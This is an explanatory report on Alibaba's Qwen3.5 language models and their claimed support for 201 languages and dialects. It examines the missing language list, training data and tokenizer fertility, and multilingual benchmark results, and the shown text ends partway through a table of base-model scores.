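# Qwen3.5's expansion to 201 languages and dialects

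## What Alibaba announced and what the number counts

Qwen3.5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out instructions. The Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, released the first of these models on 16 February 2026. Alibaba (2026) said in its press release that the models support 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in the previous generation, Qwen3. The company set no minimum quality for a language to count as supported, and it named only a handful of the additions.

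### The release

The first model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, is named for its size. It has 397 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 17 billion of them for each piece of text. This design, called mixture-of-experts, lowers the cost of running the model.

Alibaba released the model with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run it on their own computers. The technology news site The Decoder noted that the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. A linguist who doubts that the model can write Fijian can therefore test it without asking Alibaba, and a developer with a collection of Fijian texts can train it further.

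Alibaba also sells access to Qwen3.5-Plus, a version it runs on its own servers. In its press release, Alibaba uses "Qwen3.5-Plus" as a second name for the open model, while the release post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, uses it for the hosted model, which has built-in tools and can process a million tokens at once. A test result for Qwen3.5-Plus therefore probably describes the same underlying model as a result for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, though the service around it may differ.

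Smaller models followed within two weeks. On the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, Qwen (2026) lists three for 24 February (122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B) and four for 2 March (9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B). Each model has a card, a page that describes it to people who might download it. The cards for the 27B, 9B and 2B models repeat the figure of 201 in identical wording. The count stays the same even though smaller models do worse in other languages. The 4B model scores below the 9B model on all eight multilingual benchmarks on their shared card.

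### Some terms

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word of a language. If it turns 100 words of a language into 250 tokens, the fertility for that language is 2.5, and a page in it takes more computation to process than a page in a language with a fertility of 1.3. When Alibaba increased the number of languages for Qwen3.5, it also enlarged the vocabulary.

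Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of data to produce a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions unreliably. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. This produces a post-trained model, the kind people use in a chat window.

A language's resource level is the amount of digital text that exists in it. Researchers usually estimate this from web crawls, which are large automatic downloads of web pages. English has a very high resource level, and Hawaiian has a low one. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so a model whose test score rises from 80% to 85% has gained five points.

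In this report, a supported language is one that Alibaba counts as covered by the model. The count grew by 82 languages and dialects from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, and this report calls those the added languages.

### From 29 to 119 to 201

Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, supported "more than 29 languages", according to a description repeated in *CausalMix* (2026), a paper on choosing training data. The description names thirteen of them, including Russian, Arabic, Vietnamese and Thai. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* of May 2025 drops the "more than" and describes an expansion "from 29 to 119 languages and dialects".

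Qwen's announcement of Qwen3 includes a full list of the 119 languages and dialects, sorted by language family, and the entries add up to 119.

| Group in Qwen's list | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 67 | English, Russian, Hindi, Welsh, Ligurian |
| Austronesian | 12 | Indonesian, Tagalog, Javanese |
| Afro-Asiatic | 10 | Eight kinds of Arabic, Hebrew, Maltese |
| Turkic | 6 | Turkish, Kazakh, Tatar |
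| Sino-Tibetan | 4 | Chinese in two scripts, Cantonese, Burmese |
| Dravidian | 4 | Tamil, Telugu |
| Uralic | 3 | Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian |
| Tai-Kadai | 2 | Thai, Lao |
| Austroasiatic | 2 | Vietnamese, Khmer |
| Other | 9 | Japanese, Korean, Basque, Swahili |

More than half of the entries are Indo-European, and some of those are small regional languages of Europe, such as Friulian, Limburgish and Silesian. Sub-Saharan Africa has very few entries. Swahili is the only entry from Niger-Congo, the family that includes most of the region's languages. Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and, in Asia, Pashto are missing, although each has tens of millions of speakers. The list has no indigenous language of the Americas. Its Austronesian entries come from Southeast Asia, with none from the Oceanic branch, which includes Hawaiian and Fijian.

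The list also shows that Alibaba counts languages and dialects together. Arabic has eight entries, including Standard, Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian. Simplified and Traditional Chinese are separate entries, although the difference between them is one of script, and Norwegian has an entry for each of its two written standards. Merging the entries for each of these three languages would reduce the total from 119 to 110. Neither number is wrong, since linguists have no agreed line between a language and a dialect, and a model that handles only Standard Arabic may well fail a Moroccan user. But without an agreed line, counts from different developers are hard to compare.

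Some news outlets gave a different total for the previous generation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Alibaba's Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field*, reported 201 languages and dialects, "up from 82 in the prior generation". The business news site Verdict also gave 82. The earlier total was 119, according to both the list and Alibaba's announcements. The outlets, or a source they shared, probably mistook the increase (201 − 119 = 82) for the old total, though neither outlet explains its figure. The mistake makes the growth appear to be 145% instead of 69%.

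### The missing list

No comparable list has turned up for Qwen3.5. The release post on Alibaba Cloud's site gives only the two totals. The GitHub page had no list in March 2026, when Qwen still described the documentation as "coming soon", and the model cards have none either.

A complete list of Qwen3.5's supported languages probably does exist. In a table of supported languages for a related model, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) refers readers to Qwen3.5 "for the complete list of supported languages". *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026), a George Mason University study that tested five models, including Qwen3.5, reports that their documentation gave no complete list of languages. It also states that no major provider publishes such a list, which is incorrect, because Alibaba published one for Qwen3.

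In the press release, Alibaba names only a few of the new languages, citing "additional low-resource languages such as Hawaiian, Fijian, and Niger-Congo languages". All of these would fill gaps in the Qwen3 list. However, Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages, and Alibaba does not say which or how many of them it added.

Alibaba's *Our Approach*, a page about its AI principles, presents support for the 201 languages as a commitment to "historically underrepresented" ones and names Swahili, Khmer, Lao, Nepali, Telugu, Bengali and Urdu. All seven were already on the list for Qwen3, so these examples don't show which languages Qwen3.5 added.

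The number 82 is the difference between two totals, so without the list, we cannot be sure how many languages Alibaba added. If it split some old entries, for instance by adding further kinds of Arabic, then fewer than 82 of the additions are languages new to the series. If it dropped any of the 119, it must have added more than 82. The missing list also makes the claim harder to check. If the model does poorly in Yoruba or Quechua, a researcher cannot tell whether Alibaba promised to support that language.

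### Speech has its own count

The figure of 201 is about text. Qwen3.5-Omni, a member of the family that also takes in sound and video and can answer aloud, has separate and lower figures for speech. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* the team gives these numbers for the larger version, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus:

| Form | Total | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 201 | No breakdown |
| Speech that the model understands | 113 | 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects |
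| Speech that the model produces | 36 | 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects |

About a third of the 113 are Chinese dialects. The team distinguished languages from dialects differently here than in the text list, and not quite consistently, since it counts Cantonese among the 74 languages and also lists Guangdong Cantonese and Hong Kong Cantonese among the 39 dialects. The numbers are smaller for more demanding claims. In the report's abstract, the team claims "human-like emotional nuance" for ten languages, and its broadest speech recognition test covers 60.

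The team did name its 74 speech languages, which offer some indirect evidence about the text list. Seven of them are not on the Qwen3 list: Esperanto, Interlingua, Kyrgyz, Lingala, Maori, Mongolian and Uyghur. A model that transcribes speech in a language has to write that language, so these seven are probably among the 82 added ones. Lingala would then be one of the unnamed Niger-Congo languages, and Maori a third Oceanic language beside Hawaiian and Fijian. Esperanto and Interlingua are constructed languages, and nothing in the press release suggests that any were added. Adding Hawaiian and Fijian to the seven gives nine plausible names out of 82.

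### What "support" can mean

Even a complete list would not settle what it means for a model to support a language. The weakest meaning is that the training data contained some text in the language, which does not guarantee that the model can use it. A stronger one is that the model understands the language and can, for example, answer a question asked in Fijian or translate a Fijian letter into English. Writing fluent Fijian is harder, because the model has to produce correct grammar and natural phrasing instead of just recognising them. The strongest meaning is that someone has tested the model in the language and found that it reached a stated level.

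Alibaba seems to have used the weakest meaning for Qwen3. Qwen described the training data as about 36 trillion tokens "covering 119 languages and dialects", the same number of languages it called supported. The Qwen3 technical report uses the same wording, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which assesses what the company discloses, quotes it. The evidence for Qwen3.5 is thinner but suggests the same meaning. Alibaba Cloud's release post puts the growth from 119 to 201 in the section on pretraining, beside the larger vocabulary. The most likely reading is that the training data included some material in each of the 201 languages and dialects, though Alibaba does not say how much.

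On GitHub, Qwen writes that support for 201 languages and dialects allows worldwide use "with nuanced cultural and regional understanding". This is a strong claim about quality, but Alibaba gives no results by language to support it. The largest number of languages Alibaba states for any benchmark in the release post is 55.

A language count can change when it refers to a single task, such as translation. Qwen-MT, a translation model Alibaba built on Qwen3, translates between 92 languages, according to Alibaba Cloud's help page *翻译能力(Qwen-MT)* ("translation capability"). That is 27 fewer than Qwen3's 119. Part of the gap may come from counting dialects differently, but a company that sells translation has a reason to leave out languages in which the results would disappoint customers.

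Asking the model is one possible way around the missing list. Mukherjee and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B and four other models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) for a list of supported languages, using 20 different English wordings. They then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed, and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a language identification program.

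The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Llama 4 Maverick's ranged from one language to 183. Taking all 20 wordings together, the totals ran from 18 languages for Gemini to 187 for GPT-5.4 and Claude. For every model, including Qwen3.5, the total fell after GlotLID checked the sentences. The models' answers are therefore a poor substitute for the developer's account of which languages a model supports. The GlotLID check is also easy to pass, because a sentence can be recognisably Hawaiian and still be clumsy or wrong.

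The same researchers also found a gap between producing the right language and using it well. They had the models translate between English and 202 other languages, and scored the results with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one in its characters and words. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 45.5 when translating into English and 35.4 when translating out of it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because chrF++ behaves differently across target languages, but they fit the common pattern that models understand small languages better than they write them. The models also seldom declined a task. In most cases they answered at least 94% of the time, although far fewer of the answers were correct. A user who writes in a poorly covered language will usually get a confident reply, with no sign that the model is weak in that language.

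### Later models

Alibaba has announced newer models since Qwen3.5. On 3 August 2026 it unveiled Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the largest open Qwen3.5 model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Qwen4-Max became generally available on 16 November after a five-day preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba kept this model's weights closed, unlike those of its earlier flagships. Alibaba released a smaller model with open weights, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

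No language count from Alibaba has been found for any of these models, so the number of languages and dialects Qwen4 covers is unknown. The latest known figure for the series is still 201.

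## How the coverage was extended: data, filtering and vocabulary

Alibaba has explained in only a few sentences how it went from 119 languages and dialects to 201. The company says it used more and better training data, filtered the data more strictly and gave the tokenizer a larger vocabulary. Outsiders can check the vocabulary because the tokenizer comes with the open weights, but they cannot check the claims about data because Alibaba has not released the data or stated how much of it is in each language.

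### What Alibaba disclosed

In the release post, Alibaba Cloud writes that it used far more "visual-text tokens" for Qwen3.5 than for the previous generation, presumably tokens from both images and text. The data included "enriched" Chinese, English, multilingual, science and reasoning material "under stricter filtering". The vocabulary grew from about 150,000 tokens to about 250,000. In its press release, Alibaba puts the total training data at "trillions of vision-language tokens", which includes images and video as well as text.

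"Enriched" multilingual data could mean text in new languages, more text in languages already supported, or text that other models translated or wrote. A larger supply of captioned images might not include captions in a given language, such as Fijian.

In its release blog post, Qwen promised further results in an "upcoming technical report", but no such report on the main Qwen3.5 models has turned up. In August 2026, six months after the release, Qwen's GitHub page still gave the blog post as the reference for Qwen3.5. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026) also cites the blog post for Qwen3.5, although it cites full technical reports for Qwen3 and several other models.

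The closest substitute is the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* of April 2026, which describes the extra training that turned Qwen3.5 into a model for sound and video. The main stage of that training used about 4 trillion tokens, of which 0.92 trillion were text. The report doesn't break down the text by language, but it does give a rough split for the component that processes audio: 35% Chinese, 35% English and 30% other languages. Even a split this rough would be useful for the text data behind the 201 languages.

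Alibaba has also not published its filter thresholds or any experiment that changes one thing at a time. Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, it changed the architecture, the data, the vocabulary and the later training. The new base model scores higher than Qwen3's on multilingual tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from new data and how much from a better architecture.

Alibaba has not published the share of English in Qwen3.5's pretraining data, but some developers disclose far more. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert et al., 2026), a study of maths problems in 15 languages, included the EuroLLM, Apertus and OLMo models because researchers can inspect their pretraining data. English makes up about 50% of the data for EuroLLM, 40% for Apertus and 90% for OLMo.

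### What is known about Qwen3's data

The Qwen3 technical report gives a better idea of how the team works, though not of what it did for Qwen3.5. For Qwen3, the team collected twice as many tokens as for Qwen2.5. Some of the new text came from PDF-like documents. One model recognised the text and another cleaned it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Other models generated trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

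The team then built a "multilingual data annotation system" and used it to label more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. With these labels, it could choose and mix individual documents instead of whole sources. It trained small test models on different mixtures and compared them to find a good mixture.

The first stage of pretraining used over 30 trillion tokens. The second used about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger proportion of science, code, reasoning and machine-written text. Little material of that kind exists in small languages, so their share of the data probably fell in this stage, though the team gives no figures.

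In its assessment of Qwen3, Stanford CRFM found this account too vague. It gave Alibaba no points for explaining how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used, how it crawled the web or how it processed what it collected. Alibaba did get points for disclosing the total size of the data and the sources and purpose of its machine-written text. That assessment predates Qwen3.5, which has less documentation. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Qwen3.5's training data and methods as undisclosed.

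### How developers usually select web text

Developers of multilingual models generally identify the language of each web page, remove duplicates, score the remaining pages for quality and decide how much of each language to use. Each step goes wrong more often for small languages. Alibaba has not said which of these steps it took for Qwen3.5, or how.

A language identification program predicts a page's language, usually from short sequences of letters. Even a very accurate program can fill a rare language's collection with pages in other languages. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in Fijian. The program recognises 95% of the Fijian pages and wrongly labels only 0.01% of the others as Fijian. Its "Fijian" collection would contain 9,500 Fijian pages and about 100,000 others, so 91% of it would be in some other language. If the same crawl held 40 million French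 pages, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.25% of the French collection was in other languages. In practice the program is also less accurate on Fijian, because its developers had fewer examples to train it on.

Developers remove duplicate pages because training on the same page many times wastes computation and tends to make the model memorise it. They find near-duplicates by comparing overlapping sequences of words, and drop pages that share too many. In a small language, much of the online text may be one Bible translation repeated across many sites, or encyclopaedia articles that a program generated from a template. Removing these repeats may leave very little text, but if developers keep them, the model learns a narrow kind of writing.

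To filter for quality, developers use a program that rates each page, for instance by how closely it resembles a textbook, and drop pages below a threshold. The program learns from rated examples, mostly in English or another major language, so it may underrate a good page in Yoruba or overrate a poor machine translation. Simple rules also work poorly for some languages. A rule against pages with unusually long words penalises languages that build long words out of many parts, and a rule that uses spaces to count words fails in Thai and Lao, which do not put spaces between words.

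Alibaba's "stricter filtering" could have helped or harmed the added languages. Removing mislabelled pages helps a language like Fijian more than it helps French. But a higher quality threshold, applied equally to all languages, could remove most of what little good text a small language has.

The last decision is how often the model sees each language. A common method gives language *i*, which has *n*ᵢ tokens of text, this share of the training data:

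*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ^α

With α = 1, each language gets a share proportional to its text. As α falls towards 0, the shares become more equal. Take two languages, one with a trillion tokens of text and one with 10 million, and a training run of a trillion tokens:

| α | Share of the small language | Tokens drawn from it | Times the model reads its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10 million | 1 |
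| 0.7 | 0.03% | 316 million | 32 |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 31 billion | About 3,100 |

At α = 1, the small language almost disappears from the training mixture. At α = 0.3, it gets a meaningful share, but the model trains on the same text thousands of times and learns little after the first several passes. No value of α makes up for missing text. The Qwen3 team compared mixtures on small test models. If the team judged the mixtures by benchmarks, languages outside those benchmarks could not affect the result.

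### How byte-pair encoding works

The Qwen3.5 tokenizer uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Its first 256 tokens are the possible values of a byte, a unit of computer storage. To build the rest of the vocabulary, a program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

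A sample of ten Swahili words might contain *watu* ("people") five times, *kitu* ("thing") three times and *wao* ("they") twice. Each letter takes one byte, so the sample starts with 38 single-byte tokens.

| Pair joined | Times it occurs | *watu* | *kitu* | Tokens in the sample | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | w a t u | k i t u | 38 | 3.8 |
| t + u | 8 | w a tu | k i tu | 30 | 3.0 |
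| w + a | 7 | wa tu | k i tu | 23 | 2.3 |
| wa + tu | 5 | watu | k i tu | 18 | 1.8 |
| k + i | 3 | watu | ki tu | 15 | 1.5 |
| ki + tu | 3 | watu | kitu | 12 | 1.2 |

Each merge saves one token every time its pair occurs. If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, *watu* becomes a single token, while the rarer *kitu* still takes three tokens. With room for two more merges, *kitu* becomes a single token too. A larger vocabulary therefore lowers fertility, though later merges usually save fewer tokens than earlier ones.

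Other scripts start at a disadvantage. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, explain that a basic Latin letter takes one byte in the standard encoding, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter usually takes two, and a Thai, Chinese or Devanagari character takes three. Hindi uses Devanagari, so the two-letter Hindi word जल (*jal*, "water") starts as six tokens, shown here in the usual notation for bytes:

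| Pair joined | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | E0 A4 9C E0 A4 B2 | 6 |
| E0 + A4 | E0A4 9C E0A4 B2 | 4 |
| E0A4 + 9C | ज E0A4 B2 | 3 |
| E0A4 + B2 | ज ल | 2 |
| ज + ल | जल | 1 |

The tokenizer needs four merges to make this word a single token, while a two-letter English word needs one. Hindi has enough text online to get many merges, but languages with rare scripts often don't, so their text stays close to single bytes. Kim and Jung built a tokenizer of this type with 16,000 tokens from text in 101 languages. For seven languages in the Tibetan, Myanmar, Ol Chiki and Tifinagh scripts, it needed an average of 309 tokens per sentence, compared with 35 for the same sentences in English.

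The tokenizer can represent text in any language because all text consists of bytes. A developer can therefore add languages without changing the vocabulary.

A larger vocabulary does not necessarily make token counts more equal across languages. When Kim and Jung tried vocabulary sizes from 16,000 to 256,000, inequality tended to rise with size because some languages gained much more than others. Tokenizer training adds tokens for character sequences that are frequent in the sample text. Alibaba has not described its sample, so the roughly 100,000 extra tokens may have gone mainly to the added languages or to Korean, Russian and computer code.

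### Measured fertility in Qwen3

Fertility figures for Qwen3 show where the series stood before the change. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares tokenizers on the same professionally translated sentences. Here are its results for Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's o200k tokenizer and BLOOM, an open model from 2022:

| Language | Qwen3 | Gemma 4 | o200k | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
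| French | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.29 |
| Hausa | 2.12 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| Yoruba | 2.93 | 2.55 | 2.26 | 1.69 |

All four are about equally efficient in English. In Yoruba, which was not on Alibaba's language list for Qwen3, Qwen3 needs 73% more tokens than BLOOM. BLOOM has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, roughly the same size as Qwen3.5's. Its developers included Yoruba in the training data but not Hausa, and in Hausa it is less efficient than both Gemma 4 and o200k. A vocabulary of this size can therefore suit a West African language well if developers give that language enough weight in the sample text.

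Inclusion among Qwen3's 119 languages and dialects did not guarantee a language low fertility, meaning few tokens per word. Ukrainian was included, but *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3 needs about 3.90 tokens per word of Ukrainian court decisions, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick needs 2.43.

An earlier increase in vocabulary size also helped some languages much more than others. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary was about as large as Qwen3's, with two older models with vocabularies of only 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5 needed 38–58% fewer tokens than the better of the two in Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only 3–11% fewer in the other ten languages tested. In the four Indian languages among those ten, a Qwen2.5 token still covered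 only about one character, compared with 4.7 in English.

Figures from different studies are hard to combine because fertility depends on the text and on what counts as a word. For the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives 1.3 for English and 1.5 for French, while *The African Language Tax* gives 1.22 and 1.44. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles originally written in each language and counts characters instead of words for Chinese.

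### What fertility means for users

Companies that host models usually charge per token. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* gives a price of $2.40 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus. If Qwen3.5 had the same fertility as Qwen3, a million words of output would cost about $3.00 in English and $7.00 in Yoruba. The Yoruba text would also take about 2.3 times as long to produce, because generation time grows with the number of tokens.

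High fertility also reduces how much text the model can process at once. According to its model card, the largest open model has a standard limit of 262,144 tokens, including its answer. At Qwen3's fertility, that is about 209,000 words of English but only 89,000 words of Yoruba. The comparison is rough, since the same content can take more words in one language than in another.

Lower fertility would improve all of this, but it would not by itself make the model better at Yoruba. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that fertility was not among the main predictors of accuracy across languages.

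### The claim of 10–60% better efficiency

Alibaba Cloud writes that the larger vocabulary "boosts encoding/decoding efficiency by 10–60% across most languages". It does not define efficiency, and the claim has two plausible meanings. Take a text that needs 100 tokens in Qwen3:

| Meaning of "efficiency" | Tokens after a 10% gain | Tokens after a 60% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text per token | 90.9 | 62.5 |
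| Tokens saved | 90 | 40 |

The two readings differ little at the low end, but at the high end a text needs 37.5% fewer tokens under one reading and 60% fewer under the other. The 37.5% reading fits the wording better, since a 60% boost to efficiency most naturally means 60% more text per token. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the new vocabulary reduces token counts by 15–40% for non-Latin scripts. It names no source for these numbers, but its upper figure is much closer to 37.5% than to 60%.

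On the first reading, a 60% gain in Ukrainian would lower the fertility for court decisions from 3.90 to 2.44, about level with Llama 4, while a 10% gain would lower it only to 3.55. Alibaba gives no results for individual languages, so Ukrainian could be anywhere in that range, or outside it, since the claim covers only "most languages".

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) independently compares token counts across languages for Qwen3.5-4B and an older Qwen3 model, and its results support the general direction of the claim. It reports improvements in several languages, but languages in non-Latin scripts still need disproportionately many tokens. No published fertility figures for Qwen3.5 in named languages were found, though a researcher could easily produce them by running both tokenizers on a few hundred translated sentences on an ordinary laptop.

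### What the larger vocabulary costs

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In the largest open Qwen3.5 model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, and Qwen's model card gives the vocabulary size as 248,320 entries. This total includes some unused entries that round it up to a size convenient for the hardware. The embedding table therefore has 248,320 × 4,096 parameters, or about 1.02 billion. With a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, it would have about 0.61 billion.

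The model uses a second table of the same size at the output to score every token in the vocabulary when choosing the next one. The model card lists the two tables separately and does not indicate that they share parameters, so together they probably take up about 2.03 billion parameters, only 0.5% of the model's 397 billion. But the model uses the whole output table for every token it writes, and that table alone equals 6% of the 17 billion parameters active at a time.

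When a vocabulary contains more long, rare tokens, each one appears less often in training, so the model has fewer chances to learn what it means. A single token for a whole Fijian word saves computation, but it works well only if the training data contains that word often enough.

The vocabulary takes up the largest share of parameters in the smallest model. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*, a hosting company's copy of the model card, lists the same 248,320 entries for the 0.8B model, with 1,024 numbers each. This model uses one table for both input and output, but the table still takes up about 254 million parameters, nearly a third of the total. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have needed about 154 million, leaving 100 million more for the rest of the model.

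## Alibaba's own multilingual benchmarks

Alibaba published Qwen3.5's results on eight multilingual tests, and the largest model beat its predecessor on all of them. But the company reports only an average score for each test, and most of the tests include few or none of the added languages.

### What the tests ask

| Test | Task | Languages | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | School and professional knowledge | 14 | English, translated by people |
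| MMLU-ProX | Harder knowledge and reasoning | 29 | English, translated by models and checked by experts |
| NOVA-63 | Knowledge in 63 disciplines | 14 | Written in each language |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions | 44 | Written in each language |
| Global PIQA | Everyday common sense | More than 100 | Written in each language |
| PolyMATH | Maths problems | 18 | Translated |
| WMT24++ | Translation | 55 | English texts with human translations |
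| MAXIFE | Following instructions | 23 | English, translated and checked by native speakers |

The first five are multiple-choice tests, scored by the percentage of correct answers. MMMLU is OpenAI's translation of MMLU, an English test of 57 subjects from primary-school maths to law. A question might describe a patient's symptoms and offer four diagnoses, so random guessing scores about 25%. MMLU-ProX is a translation of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. MMLU-ProX has 11,829 questions in each language.

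Translated tests ask a model the same questions in every language, which makes the scores easier to compare. However, a question about American law is still about American law when translated into Yoruba, and some questions don't work in translation. In *Global PIQA*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025) describe translating common-sense questions into 131 language varieties. They had to drop one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both.

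Tests written in each language avoid this problem, but their difficulty can vary between languages. INCLUDE takes its questions from local school, university and professional exams. NOVA-63 has 89,107 questions across 14 languages. For Global PIQA, native speakers wrote at least 100 questions per language about things most people in their community know, such as saunas and reindeer for Finnish and bicycle repair for Dutch. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, so guessing gives 50%. A few groups tested native speakers, who averaged about 95%.

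PolyMATH has four levels of difficulty. Its standard score gives each level twice the weight of the one below:

score = (*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + 8*a*₄) / 15

Here *a*₁ is the accuracy on the easiest level and *a*₄ on the hardest. A model with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% scores 54, although its plain average is 67.5. Alibaba does not state whether it used this weighting.

In WMT24++, the model translates English texts such as news and social media posts into other languages. Alibaba Cloud used a harder subset of these texts, which it chose "after difficulty labeling and rebalancing". It does not explain how it chose them, so its scores are not comparable with other published WMT24++ results.

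MAXIFE tests whether a model does what the user asks. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma et al., 2025) combines 795 everyday requests with one to three exact instructions each. In one Zulu prompt, the model must write a song protesting against a teacher's unreasonable behaviour. The song must have 60 to 80 words, identical first and last sentences, and three asterisks at the start of every paragraph. A script checks instructions like these, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grades qualities such as tone.

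Liu and colleagues grade each instruction from 0 to 1 and calculate two scores. The loose score is the average grade, while the strict score is the average after counting every grade below 1 as 0. Grades of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give a loose score of 50% and a strict score of 25%. Alibaba Cloud reports "accuracy" without specifying which score it used. With either score, MAXIFE only partly tests language quality, since a song in clumsy Zulu can still meet a word-count instruction.

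### The scores

The release post compares Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the top model of the previous generation, and with the leading models of February 2026:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | 84.7 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| NOVA-63 | 59.1 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
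| INCLUDE | 85.6 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.5 |
| Global PIQA | 89.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| PolyMATH | 73.3 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| WMT24++ | 78.9 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| MAXIFE | 88.2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 |

Qwen3.5 has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen3-Max-Thinking but scored 1.3 points higher in translation, 8.6 higher in maths and between 3 and 7 higher on the other tests. Gemini 3 Pro led on six of the eight tests and GPT-5.2 led on MAXIFE, by 0.2 points. Qwen3.5 led only on NOVA-63, but it beat Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on all eight.

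Part of the improvement could simply reflect a better model, one that knows more in any language. MMLU-ProX helps to separate the two effects because it has an English counterpart:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (English) | MMLU-ProX (29 languages) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.8 | 87.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 89.5 | 85.7 | 3.8 |
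| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 85.7 | 78.5 | 7.2 |

From Qwen3-Max-Thinking to Qwen3.5, the score rose by 2.1 points in English but by 6.2 across the 29 languages. Qwen3.5's score therefore drops much less than its predecessor's when the questions are not in English. This is probably the best evidence in the release that Alibaba specifically improved the model's performance in languages other than English.

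The win on NOVA-63 is harder to interpret. Baosong Yang, Junyang Lin and Dayiheng Liu co-wrote both *NOVA-63* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) and the Qwen3 technical report. Qwen models do unusually well on the test. Even the 9B model, which scores 55.9, beats GPT-5.2, although it trails by at least five points on each of the other seven tests. Perhaps Qwen's training data resembles the exam material in NOVA-63 more closely than its rivals' data does. Writing the test does not guarantee a win, however, since Qwen researchers also created PolyMATH, where Qwen3.5 finished well behind Gemini and Claude.

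### The base models

The scores above are for post-trained models, and post-training can raise scores without teaching a model more of a language. A model that learns to reason at length or check its answers will do better on a multiple-choice test in Hindi even if its Hindi hasn't improved. Alibaba Cloud attributes Qwen3.5's post-training gains mainly to a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

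Scores for base models say more about pretraining, the stage in which the model first reads text in the added languages. The release post compares the base model of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with that of Qwen3-235B-A22B:

| Test | Qwen3 base | Qwen3.5 base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 87.33 | 88.61 | 1.28 |
| MMMLU | 81.27 | 85.82 | 4.55 |
| INCLUDE | 75.26 | 79.27 | 4.01 |
| Nova | 66.52 | 67.55 | 1.03 |

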